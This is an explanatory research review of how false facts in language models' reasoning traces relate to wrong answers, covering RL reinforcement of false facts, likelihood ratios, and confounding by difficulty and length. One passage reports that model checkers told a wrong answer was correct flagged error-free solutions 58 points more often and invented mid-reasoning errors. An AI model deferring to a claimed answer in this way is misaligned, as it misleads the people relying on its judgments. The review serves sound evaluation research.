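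The average score across all the models and both question sets was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false facts from questions left out of training. The comparison matters because training can make a model more confident in general, which could raise recall even for facts that no reward had reinforced.

Those untrained questions differed from the others in more than the reward, so false facts from unsuccessful attempts are a useful second comparison. On TriviaQA, these false facts scored below zero for all six models, from −0.09 to −3.01. On QuALITY, they scored close to zero, between −1.30 and 1.15. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that rewarding the right answer strengthened the false facts.

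On TriviaQA, each model's scores for retracted and unretracted false facts differed by at most 0.18 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A retraction can lead to a correct answer, but the reward then reinforces the false sentence along with the correction.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question:

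**advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

The larger an attempt's advantage, the more strongly training reinforces it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If only one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about 2.65. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false fact about seven times as strongly in the only correct answer to a hard question as in a correct answer to an easy one. A model may also be most likely to guess at the surrounding facts when the question is hard.

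The rise in recall also lasted. After a second pass through the training questions, the models generally chose the false facts about as often as they had just after the first reinforcement. PPO, another common training method, produced similar scores, as might be expected since it also rewards only the outcome.

Memorisation could make interference hard to distinguish from missing knowledge. A model may first write a false fact because of something in the context, even though it could have given the true one when asked separately. If training reinforces the false fact strongly enough, the model may later give it even when asked separately. The test that Hu and colleagues used would then classify the error as a knowledge gap.

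#### What the multiple-choice test leaves out

The memorization score doesn't measure how often a model would state the false fact unprompted. A multiple-choice question about the location of Mount Everest might offer Arizona as an option, so the model only has to select it. In an ordinary response, the model would have to produce "Arizona" out of all possible continuations, and it might not mention the location at all.

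The options often leave out the truth as well. In a hand check of 200 TriviaQA questions, only 39 included the true answer among the options, and none of the QuALITY questions checked did. A model may therefore choose the false fact because the alternatives look worse. This helps explain why recall on QuALITY was already between 61% and 80% before the models trained on the facts. The models would clearly not have stated those facts that often without being shown them as options.

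Because the score measures a change, a weakness that affects every checkpoint equally should largely cancel out. The results were also similar on the 39 questions that did include the true answer. Over the first pass of training, the model went from choosing the true answer on 27 of them to 15, and from choosing the false fact on 8 to 14. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", models became 7.23 percentage points less likely to choose "None of the above" after training on the false fact.

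The researchers also measured how likely a model was to generate the false fact when given the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. This probability rose sharply after training rewarded the fact, with no comparable rise for facts from untrained questions. But a statement can become several times more likely and still be rare. To find out how often models repeat these false facts, researchers would have to let them answer freely before and after training and count how often the facts appear.

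## How is the link between a false fact and a wrong answer measured?

To measure the link, researchers label each response for whether its final answer is right and whether its rationale contains a false fact. The usual measures of the link all come from a two-by-two table that counts the four possible combinations.

Ishii and colleagues made several such tables when they checked GPT-4's stated facts by hand. One sample had 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set whose questions require two or more facts from Wikipedia:

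| | All stated facts true | False fact in the rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 39 | 18 | 57 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Four figures follow from this table:

- The base rate of wrong answers, before anyone looks at the rationale, is 43/100, or 43%.
- The chance of a wrong answer given a false fact is 43/61, or 70%.
- The chance of a false fact given a wrong answer is 43/43, or 100%.
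- The chance of a false fact given a right answer is 18/57, or just under 32%. These 18 are spurious correct answers, meaning right answers whose rationale rests on a false fact.

Of the 61 answers that came with a false fact, 43 (70%) were wrong, and every wrong answer (100%) came with a false fact. These two percentages are easy to confuse. Someone who has found a false fact and wants to know whether to trust the answer needs the 70%. That figure means little without the base rate, which is the 43% of all answers that were wrong.

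### The likelihood ratio

Doctors have the same problem with medical tests, since the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, recommend a measure that separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. Applied to rationales, it is:

**likelihood ratio = chance of a false fact given a wrong answer / chance of a false fact given a right answer**

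For the 2Wiki sample, this ratio is 100% divided by 31.6%, or about 3.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that false facts were equally common with right and wrong answers, so they would not help predict wrong answers. Parikh and colleagues describe ratios from 2 to 5 as a small increase in likelihood, 5 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as large and often conclusive.

The ratio multiplies the odds of a wrong answer. A base rate of 43% means odds of 43 to 57, or 0.75. Multiplying by 3.2 gives odds of 2.4, and converting these to a probability, 2.4/(1 + 2.4), gives the 70%. If a model were wrong on only 4% of questions and the ratio were still 3.2, a false fact would raise the chance of a wrong answer to about 12%, so the answer would still very probably be right. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, a glaucoma test has a ratio of 20, but 2.5% of patients have the disease, so a positive result raises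 a patient's chance of having it to only a little over a third.

The catch is that the ratio may not stay the same when the questions change. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, provide unusually exact evidence of this. They trained a small model on artificial arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations, tested it on longer ones, and had a program check every step of its traces. The errors were mostly logical, such as using the wrong quantity, so these are not rates of false facts. But the arithmetic of the table is the same, and there were 4,096 problems at each length. The following figures come from their counts:

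| Operations in the problem | Base rate of wrong answers | Wrong answer given an invalid trace | Invalid trace given a right answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2% | 59% | 0.5% | 120 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 68% | 7.5% | 11 |
| 23 | 42.0% | 68% | 31.6% | 3 |

From 20 to 23 operations, an invalid trace became much weaker evidence of a wrong answer, even though the chance of a wrong answer given an invalid trace stayed at 68%. The evidence weakened because the base rate of wrong answers more than doubled and invalid traces became common among right answers too.

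### Different questions, different tables

Ishii and colleagues made similar tables for HotpotQA, another English set, and for JEMHopQA, which is in Japanese. They also drew samples of 30 numerical comparisons, such as which of two people was born first, from these three sets and from a fourth called DROP. The first four columns of figures are their percentages of all answers, which add up to less than 100% in some rows because of formatting errors or rounding. The last three columns are calculated from the first four.

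| Question set | Right, facts true | Right, false fact | Wrong, facts true | Wrong, false fact | Base rate of wrong answers | Wrong given a false fact | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 42% | 84% | 7.1 |
| 2Wiki | 39.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 43% | 70% | 3.2 |
| JEMHopQA | 47.5 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 34.1 | 36% | 68% | 3.9 |
| HotpotQA, numerical | 73.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 7% | 29% | 5.4 |
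| 2Wiki, numerical | 40.0 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 13% | 22% | 1.9 |
| JEMHopQA, numerical | 50.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 13% | 27% | 2.4 |
| DROP, numerical | 46.7 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 17% | 31% | 2.3 |

In the three general samples, most answers with a false fact were wrong. In the numerical samples, most were right, because a wrong date often leaves the order of two dates unchanged. A false fact still made a wrong answer more likely in 2Wiki's numerical comparisons, where 22% of answers with a false fact were wrong, against a base rate of 13%. The 43% base rate for 2Wiki as a whole is not the right comparison, because it includes other kinds of question.

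The 70% for the general 2Wiki sample combines very different kinds of question. Eighteen of the 100 questions were what Ishii and colleagues call bridge-comparisons, such as which of two films has the older director. GPT-4 got 14 of these right, 10 of them with a false fact, and all 4 of its wrong answers had one too. So of the 14 answers with a false fact, 4 were wrong, or 29%. Another 55 were composition questions, which follow a chain, such as from a man to his father to the father's birthplace. Only one right answer to these came with a false fact, while roughly 35 answers were wrong, which puts the chance of a wrong answer given a false fact at about 97%. A sample with more bridge-comparisons and fewer composition questions would have given a much lower figure than 70%, even if GPT-4 had performed the same on each kind.

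These samples are also small. The 22% is 4 answers out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 45%. The difference between 84% on HotpotQA and 70% on 2Wiki could also be due to chance.

### How the labels affect the result

The cell for wrong answers with true facts is nearly empty partly because of how Ishii and colleagues counted. For the question of where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born, the last fact GPT-4 writes is the birthplace, which is also the answer. If the answer is wrong, that fact will nearly always be false too, whatever information GPT-4 had about the father. Gekhman and colleagues left out such statements for this reason.

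Yeadon and colleagues checked 237 physics solutions and also found no wrong answer without a false step. Of these solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 24 had a right answer and a false step, and 83 had a wrong answer and a false step. A solution with a false step therefore had a 78% chance of a wrong answer, compared with 35% for all solutions, and the likelihood ratio was 6.4. But if the step that states the answer is checked too, every wrong answer must come with at least one false step. Puduppully and colleagues did find wrong answers with valid traces, 109 of them at 23 operations, but their program checked only which quantities a step used, not whether the step should have added or multiplied them.

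Some of the rationales in the "false fact" column may contain no false fact. Ishii and colleagues counted GPT-4's facts as correct only if they were also sufficient to answer the question. One question asked where a British actor who starred in a 1946 musical comedy had lived as an adult. GPT-4 correctly answered the United States but never named the film or the actor, so they classed the answer as spurious. The number of spurious answers for HotpotQA is also inconsistent, with eight in the main table but six in the breakdown by type. Using six instead of eight would raise the chance of a wrong answer given a false fact from 84% to 87%.

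Whether an answer is labeled right or wrong can also depend on how it is scored. In the 2Wiki table, 57% of answers are right, but when Ishii and colleagues scored answers automatically and required an exact match, an average of 48% passed over three runs. That stricter standard would raise the base rate of wrong answers from 43% to 52%.

Whoever checks the facts should ideally not know whether the answer is right, because that knowledge can affect what they find. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by having eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer raised the models' error detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the rate fell by 8 points, which could be chance. Knowing the correct answer therefore made errors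 seem more concentrated among wrong answers than they would have otherwise.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave seven of the models a wrong answer and said it was correct. The models then flagged error-free solutions 58 points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning rather than at the conclusion. A table based on such checkers' judgments would show a strong link between false steps and wrong answers even if many of the false steps did not exist.

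### How difficulty can create a link

Even with perfect labels, false facts and wrong answers can be correlated because both are more common on hard questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. On the easy ones, it is right 80% of the time, and 10% of its traces contain a false fact. On the hard ones, it is right 20% of the time, and 70% of its traces contain a false fact. Suppose also that false facts have no effect on the answer, so within each group, traces with and without one are equally likely to end in a right answer.

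| | Clean traces | Right answers among them | Traces with a false fact | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Hard questions | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| All questions | 120 | 78 (65%) | 80 | 22 (27.5%) |

Traces without false facts lead to correct answers 65% of the time, against 27.5% for traces with them, because most of the clean traces belong to easy questions. The likelihood ratio pooled across difficulty levels is 2.6, not much below the 3.2 for the 2Wiki sample, but within each level it is exactly 1. A ratio of about 3 is therefore weak evidence that false facts cause wrong answers.

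The pooled figures could still help someone who doesn't know which questions are hard. In the example, half of all answers are wrong, but 72.5% of answers with a false fact are wrong, so a false fact is a useful warning even though it doesn't cause the wrong answer. It adds no information for someone who already knows how hard each question is.

One way to remove the effect of difficulty is to collect many traces for each question and compare them only with one another, as Gekhman and colleagues did with clean and hallucinated traces. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to study the length and structure of traces from ten reasoning models. They generated 16 traces per question. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average from a measure such as length, did the same for correctness, and tested whether the two differences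 were correlated. In the invented example above, the correlation would be zero.

Removing the differences between questions can change the conclusion. Feng and colleagues measured how much of each trace a model spent reviewing its earlier steps. In the raw trends for the hardest mathematics questions, more review went with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while results for the other two models they plotted were mixed. After they removed the differences between questions, more review went with lower accuracy for most of the ten models, though Claude remained an exception in mathematics.

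The method needs questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Feng and colleagues dropped the rest, since a question the model got right all 16 times has no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The results therefore don't cover the questions that are easiest or hardest for the model.

### How length can hide a link or create one

Many studies mark a trace as false if it contains at least one false fact. This works poorly for long traces. If each sentence is false with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that a trace of *n* sentences contains at least one false fact is:

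**1 − 0.7ⁿ**

This is 66% for three sentences and 97% for ten, so nearly every ten-sentence trace would be marked, whether its answer was right or wrong. These numbers are realistic, since the Qwen3-14B traces on TriviaQA described earlier averaged about 13 sentences, and 27% of those sentences contained a false fact.

A real link can almost disappear when traces are long, because most of them contain a false fact whether or not the answer is right. Suppose each sentence has a 20% chance of being false in traces with a right answer and a 40% chance in traces with a wrong one. With one sentence per trace, the likelihood ratio is 2. With ten independent sentences, 89% of right-answer traces and 99% of wrong-answer traces contain a false fact, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

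The number of false sentences is still informative. Four or more would occur in 62% of wrong-answer traces but only 12% of right-answer ones, a ratio of about 5. Only 11% of right-answer traces and 0.6% of wrong-answer ones would have no false sentences, so a clean trace would be rare but would suggest a right answer. Similarly, Parikh and colleagues prefer a separate ratio for each level of a graded medical test result, because dividing results into positive and negative loses information.

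Length has a similar but milder effect in real responses. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) checked the claims in AI agents' answers to 230 financial requests. When Kimi K3's answers were ranked by number of claims, the share containing at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the shortest quarter to 81% in the longest. The share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Kimi's answers averaged 73 claims, and the longest quarter must have averaged more, so if unconfirmed claims occurred independently, over 90% of the answers in that quarter would have contained at least one. The actual figure is lower because unconfirmed claims cluster, with 62% of them coming from the worst-affected 10% of questions.

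Length can also create a link between false facts and wrong answers where there would otherwise be none, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Suppose 10% of sentences are false whether the answer is right or wrong, but traces with right answers have five sentences and those with wrong answers have ten. Then 41% of the traces with right answers and 65% of those with wrong answers contain a false fact, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more complex methods did. Researchers should therefore test whether a false-fact check predicts wrong answers better than trace length does.

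It isn't clear why wrong answers are longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether models write more because a question is hard or whether writing more introduces errors. Comparing traces for the same question doesn't fully control for length, because Feng and colleagues found that the longer traces were still usually less accurate. Researchers would also need to compare traces of similar length, or measure the share of sentences that are false.

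Another option is to record how serious each error is. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models list the defects in reasoning traces and grade each one as neutral, minor, major or fatal. In a trace for an olympiad problem, one panel member graded a false claim about the roots of an equation as fatal because the rest of that part of the argument depended on it. A table that counted only fatal errors would mark fewer of the long traces. However, their benchmark tests measured only whether the panel flagged the right steps, not whether its severity grades were accurate.

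## When a rationale contains a false fact, how often is the answer wrong?

In the studies below, the share of answers that were wrong when the rationale contained a false or unsupported statement ranged from about 40% to 94%. The lowest figure comes from a medical quiz in which the model got most answers right. The highest comes from a 2022 test for which researchers picked many questions because the model got them wrong. The link between false statements and wrong answers looks much weaker when researchers compare several attempts at the same question.

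### The first direct test

Ye and Durrett ran the first direct test in 2022, with four models that are now obsolete: OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) and text-davinci-002. They used 250 questions from each of three datasets. The first consisted of artificial passages about invented people. The second was an adversarial version of HotpotQA, in which two paragraphs contained the necessary facts and two similar ones were distractions. In the third, E-SNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

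The researchers called an explanation "factual" if it agreed with the supplied text. They checked this with a program for all four models on the artificial data, and by hand for InstructGPT's explanations on HotpotQA. They did not rate factuality on E-SNLI, where explanations often rest on common sense that the text neither confirms nor contradicts.

For each test they published the model's accuracy, the share of explanations that were factual, and the share of cases in which the two agreed, meaning that the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer wrong and the explanation nonfactual. Those three percentages are enough to rebuild the two-by-two table:

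**right and factual = (accuracy + factuality + agreement − 100%) / 2**

When InstructGPT explained first on HotpotQA, the three figures were 62.0%, 79.6% and 80.0%. The formula gives 60.8%, or 152 of the 250 questions, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Factual explanation | Nonfactual explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 | 155 |
| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 | 95 |
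| Total | 199 | 51 | 250 |

Of the 51 answers with a nonfactual explanation, 48 (94%) were wrong, compared with 24% of those with a factual one. Nonfactual explanations were about 26 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones (the likelihood ratio), but that figure depends on just three right answers with nonfactual explanations.

The 38% base rate partly reflects how Ye and Durrett chose the questions. They ran the model on 1,000 questions without explanations, then sampled 125 it got right and 125 it got wrong. If only 10% of answers were wrong and the ratio stayed at 26, an answer with a nonfactual explanation would have a 74% chance of being wrong.

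A factual explanation was much less conclusive, since about half of the wrong answers had one. When InstructGPT was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, it correctly copied their birth dates from the passage, 1835 and 1808, but then answered Atzerodt, who was younger. Checking whether the answer follows from the explanation would catch this error, but not most of the other wrong answers with factual explanations. The published figures imply that only 19 of the 95 wrong answers failed that check, so at least 28 had an explanation that both agreed with the passage and supported the answer. This can happen, for example, when the model accurately repeats something from a distracting paragraph.

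### A weaker link on artificial data

The same calculation works for the artificial data. The table also includes the tests in which the model gave its answer first.

| Model and data | Order | Base rate of wrong answers | Wrong given a nonfactual explanation | Wrong given a factual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explanation first | 38% | 94% | 24% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer first | 46% | 88% | 27% |
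| InstructGPT, artificial | Explanation first | 42% | 65% | 33% |
| InstructGPT, artificial | Answer first | 45% | 86% | 7% |
| OPT, artificial | Explanation first | 70% | 84% | 66% |
| OPT, artificial | Answer first | 60% | 91% | 43% |
| GPT-3, artificial | Explanation first | 53% | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-3, artificial | Answer first | 48% | 77% | 21% |
| text-davinci-002, artificial | Explanation first | 14% | 81% | 8% |
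| text-davinci-002, artificial | Answer first | 18% | 93% | 3% |

On the artificial data, the link between false explanations and wrong answers was weaker for every model when the explanation came before the answer. The link was very weak for OPT, because two thirds of its answers with factual explanations were also wrong.

The design of the questions helps explain this. Each passage describes four pairs of people, and only one pair fits the question. A model that explains first can describe the wrong pair accurately, so its explanation still counts as factual. A model that answers first and names the wrong person usually has to misstate the passage to support that answer. In one passage, Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician. When asked who calls a governor, the model answered "Tiffany" and gave the explanation that Nicholas is a governor.

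The false statement about Nicholas came after the answer, so it can't have caused it. On this dataset, false statements predicted wrong answers best when the rationale came after the answer, where they couldn't have caused the errors. HotpotQA doesn't show the same pattern, although the difference there between 94% and 88% is small enough to be chance.

### Adjusting confidence with the explanation

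Ye and Durrett also used the link to raise InstructGPT's accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% on the artificial data, where a program can check an explanation exactly. They went through the model's five most probable answers in order and took the first one with a factual explanation.

For HotpotQA they had no such program, so they scored each sentence of an explanation by the share of its words that appear in the best-matching paragraph. The whole explanation got the score of its worst sentence. A small model called a calibrator then made a new estimate of confidence from this score and the probability that InstructGPT had assigned to its answer. The calibrator has so few parameters that 32 to 64 extra questions with known answers were enough to train it.

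The test measured the system's accuracy when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every cut-off from very few questions to all of them. With 64 training questions, this average rose from 64.4 to 68.8. On E-SNLI, a similar calibrator raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples, while one that used only the model's probabilities reached 65.4%. However, the score used on E-SNLI measures word overlap with the input, and there was no measure of factuality to compare it with.

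Word overlap is a crude substitute for checking facts, as the researchers acknowledge. An explanation with one wrong number can still match the passage in all its other words. A good fact-checker would therefore probably achieve more than the gain of about four points on HotpotQA.

### A reasoning model in 2026

Gekhman and colleagues carried out a much larger audit in March 2026. Their model had no passage to read, so the audit checked whether the model's claims were true. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items followed fixed templates that ask who wrote a book, whom someone married, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. They collected 100 traces per question, or about 100,000 for each set.

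A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the facts in each trace, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each one separately by web search. A trace counted as clean if every fact was correct and as hallucinated otherwise.

The results, restated as shares of wrong answers, were:

| Question set | Clean traces: wrong answers | Hallucinated traces: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 58.6% | 73.6% |
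| EntityQuestions | 28.9% | 67.8% |

The odds of a wrong answer were about twice as high after a trace with a false fact as after a clean trace on SimpleQA-Verified, and about five times as high on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a false fact was still weak evidence of a wrong answer, because the model got about 72% of all answers wrong anyway. A clean trace was more informative there, though most answers that followed one were still wrong. On EntityQuestions, where about 43% of all answers were wrong, finding a false fact should have made a reader considerably more confident that the answer was wrong.

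The labels have two weaknesses. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some obscure but true facts probably counted as false. The researchers also verified only 20 of the checker's verdicts by hand, ten of each kind. All 20 were right, but a checker with an error rate as high as 14% would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

### Several attempts at the same question

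To remove the effect of question difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues also compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong.

Each remaining question is a point on a graph, with the accuracy of its clean traces on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of its hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a diagonal line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that when a question's clean traces are right 50% of the time, its hallucinated traces are right 42% of the time.

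#### Could noise lower the slope?

A slope below 1 can also arise by chance, because the accuracy of the clean traces is itself only an estimate. Suppose that false facts have no effect, so that each question has one true accuracy for both kinds of trace. A question that happens to do well in its few clean traces will tend to do less well in its hallucinated ones, simply because the luck doesn't carry over. The reverse happens to a question with bad luck. Both effects flatten the line, and the expected slope is:

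**slope = variance of the true accuracies / (variance of the true accuracies + average sampling variance of the clean accuracies)**

Sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a question with true accuracy *p* and *n* clean traces. If the true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6, so the formula reduces to:

**slope = n / (n + 2)**

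Even if false facts had no effect, the slope would be 0.83 with ten clean traces per question, the minimum allowed. It would be 0.91 with 20 and 0.96 with 50. Noise alone could therefore produce the published slopes if most questions had close to the minimum number of clean traces. If the number were spread evenly between 10 and 90, noise would lower the slope only to about 0.95, and roughly two thirds of the shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified would need another explanation.

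These figures depend on the assumptions. Noise has less effect if most questions have accuracies close to 0% or 100%, and more if dropping the easiest and hardest questions has left the rest bunched in the middle. It also has less effect if the fitted line has to pass through zero. Ten traces per question would then give a slope of about 0.95.

#### A comparison without a fitted line

Averaging over many questions avoids this problem because good and bad luck cancel out. Another result from the same audit comes close to the right comparison. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that generates many traces and keeps only certain kinds. For each question, they calculated the accuracy of all the traces, of those that stated facts, and of those that stated only correct facts. They then averaged over the questions, leaving out the few for which one of these groups was empty.

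| Traces kept | Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified | Accuracy on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Two thirds of the 3.4-point improvement on SimpleQA-Verified comes from keeping traces that state any facts, correct or not. This fits the paper's other experiments, in which recalling related facts helped the model find the answer. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

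Those two numbers understate the difference between clean traces and the others, because they compare clean traces with all traces that contain facts, including the clean ones. If half of each question's traces with facts were clean, the clean ones would be about 2 points more accurate than the rest on SimpleQA-Verified and 3 points on EntityQuestions. Without matching by question, the gaps were 15 and 39 points. Most of the original link between false facts and wrong answers is therefore probably due to some questions being harder for the model than others.

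The remaining gap would be larger among questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, since the averages also include questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, which can't show a gap. But some groups may have contained only one or two traces, so a difference of about a point could be partly chance. The comparison also didn't control for length, which can itself create a link between false facts and wrong answers.

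Yu and colleagues treat the audit as evidence of an association. They observed false facts that the model wrote on its own rather than inserting them, so the model's confidence or some other feature of the trace could explain why those traces led to wrong answers more often.

### When a passage is supplied

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (June 2026) returned to questions with a supplied text. They collected step-by-step reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and eight open-weight models. Some questions required combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and others came from tests of logical reasoning.

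Here, a step is "unfaithful" if the text neither supports nor implies it. On the Wikipedia questions, nearly all unfaithful steps were grounding errors, such as contradicting a passage or attaching a fact to the wrong person. On the logic questions, nearly all were faulty inferences.

Of the traces with at least one such step, 50.5% reached a wrong answer. The rate was 48.4% for the Wikipedia questions and 52.7% for the logic questions.

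These percentages are hard to interpret without a base rate. The closest available figure is the answers' F1 score, which gives partial credit for sharing words with the reference answer. It was 60% to 62% on the Wikipedia questions and 69% to 71% on the logic questions. If F1 is treated as the share of right answers, about 39% of all the Wikipedia answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those with an ungrounded step. The corresponding figures for the logic questions are about 30% and 53%. By this very rough estimate, an ungrounded statement was a weak sign of a wrong answer, and a faulty inference was a better one.

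The result for Wikipedia questions is a long way from the 94% in Ye and Durrett's HotpotQA test, although both involve combining facts from supplied passages. Several differences could account for it:

- The HotpotQA explanations usually had only two or so sentences, and the answer depended on nearly all of them. The traces in *GRACE* averaged almost five steps, so an error could more easily fall somewhere unimportant.
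- Ye and Durrett counted explanations that conflicted with the passage. Pham and colleagues also counted claims that the model had added from its own knowledge, and some of those are presumably true.
- The *GRACE* test set contains 437 traces chosen because three language models disagreed about their steps. Blatant errors, on which the three would have agreed, are probably rare in it, and those may be the errors most likely to ruin an answer.

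The selection also means that 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary traces. The human labels seem reliable, since pairs of annotators scored 0.82 for agreement on whether a step was faithful, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Still, about half of these traces end in a right answer, which is a reason not to judge reasoning by its answer. *SAFE* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Ishii and colleagues' count of spurious correct answers.

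### Medical rationales

Medicine is one of the few fields in which experts have graded rationales and answers separately. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an older model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, in separate sections. A physician from the appropriate specialty graded each section.

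GPT-4V got 81.6% of the answers right, but 35.5% of those right answers had a flaw somewhere in the rationale. Of the right answers, 27.2% had a flaw in the image description, 12.4% in the reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. Some had more than one. The flaws in medical knowledge are the closest match to false facts about the world, while an error in the image description, such as counting three scans where there are two, is a misreading of the input.

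The physicians found errors in 11.6% to 13.0% of the knowledge sections, or about 24 to 27 of the 207. About 15 of these came with a right answer and 9 to 12 with a wrong one. By this rough estimate, about 40% of the answers with flawed medical knowledge were wrong, compared with 18% of all answers. The likelihood ratio is around 3, similar to the one for Ishii and colleagues' 2Wiki sample, but the counts are so small that it could easily be 2 or 5.

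A "flaw" could also be a minor omission. The physicians knew the correct answer when they graded the rationale, so they may have noticed errors more easily when the model's answer was wrong. A second group of physicians regraded 34 cases, and agreement on the knowledge section was only moderate, at 0.56. Jin and colleagues found that physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more hidden flaws, so the less accurate physicians may have missed some.

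#### A larger successor

A larger study of text-only questions followed in December 2025. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), medical experts graded rationales from 12 models on 500 difficult questions. They identified the steps needed to reach each answer and scored each rationale by the share of those steps it contained.

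The correlation between this score and whether the answer was right averaged 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Models also ranked differently on rationales than on answers. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly (69%), but MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model, wrote the best rationales and answered only 38% correctly.

This is limited evidence about false facts because the score measures what a rationale includes. A rationale with every necessary step could get full marks despite one false statement, and a short rationale could score poorly even if it has no errors. The result does suggest that good reasoning and right answers don't always occur together in newer medical models either.

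#### Labels for every step

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, directly labelled false facts in the reasoning of small open-weight models. They found factual errors in 36% of the steps on one set of test questions and 22% on another. One question asked about blood flow in the leg veins on an ultrasound scan. One model wrote that the flow is typically triphasic (three-phase), invented an explanation involving valves, and chose "triphasic". The correct answer was "monophasic", since the three-phase pattern belongs to arteries.

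The false fact clearly supports the wrong answer here, but the labels are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens. A language model was given the correct answer and labelled the steps. Human reviewers then corrected the labels for every chain that ended in a wrong answer, but checked only a sample of the chains that ended in a right one. Any missed errors would therefore be more likely to remain in chains with right answers, which could make the link between false facts and wrong answers look stronger than it is. Zhao and colleagues collected the labels to train an error detector, and the imbalance matters less for that purpose.

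### The results side by side

The table covers the studies that compared rationales with answers. Several of its figures are reconstructed from published percentages. For comparison, 78% of the physics solutions with a false step in Yeadon and colleagues' study had a wrong answer.

| Study | Unit | What counted as false | Base rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Durrett, HotpotQA, explanation first | Short explanation | Conflict with the passage | 38% | 94% wrong if nonfactual, 24% if factual |
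| Ye and Durrett, artificial data, InstructGPT, explanation first | Two-part explanation | Any mismatch with the passage | 42% | 65% wrong if nonfactual, 33% if factual |
| Gekhman and colleagues, SimpleQA-Verified | Reasoning trace | At least one fact that a web search contradicted or could not support | About 72% | 74% wrong if hallucinated, 59% if clean |
| Gekhman and colleagues, EntityQuestions | Reasoning trace | As for SimpleQA-Verified | About 43% | 68% wrong if hallucinated, 29% if clean |
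| Pham and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | Chain of thought | At least one step without support in the passages | Perhaps 39%, from F1 | 48% wrong if ungrounded |
| Pham and colleagues, logic questions | Chain of thought | At least one step that the text does not support, usually a faulty inference | Perhaps 30%, from F1 | 53% wrong if unsupported |
| Jin and colleagues | Medical knowledge section of a rationale | Any error or omission that a physician noticed | 18% | About 40% wrong if flawed, 15% if not |
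| Zhou and colleagues | Whole rationale | Absence of a necessary step | 31% for o3, 62% for MedGemma-27B | Average correlation of 0.44 between reasoning score and right answer |

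## How can an answer be right when its rationale is factually wrong?

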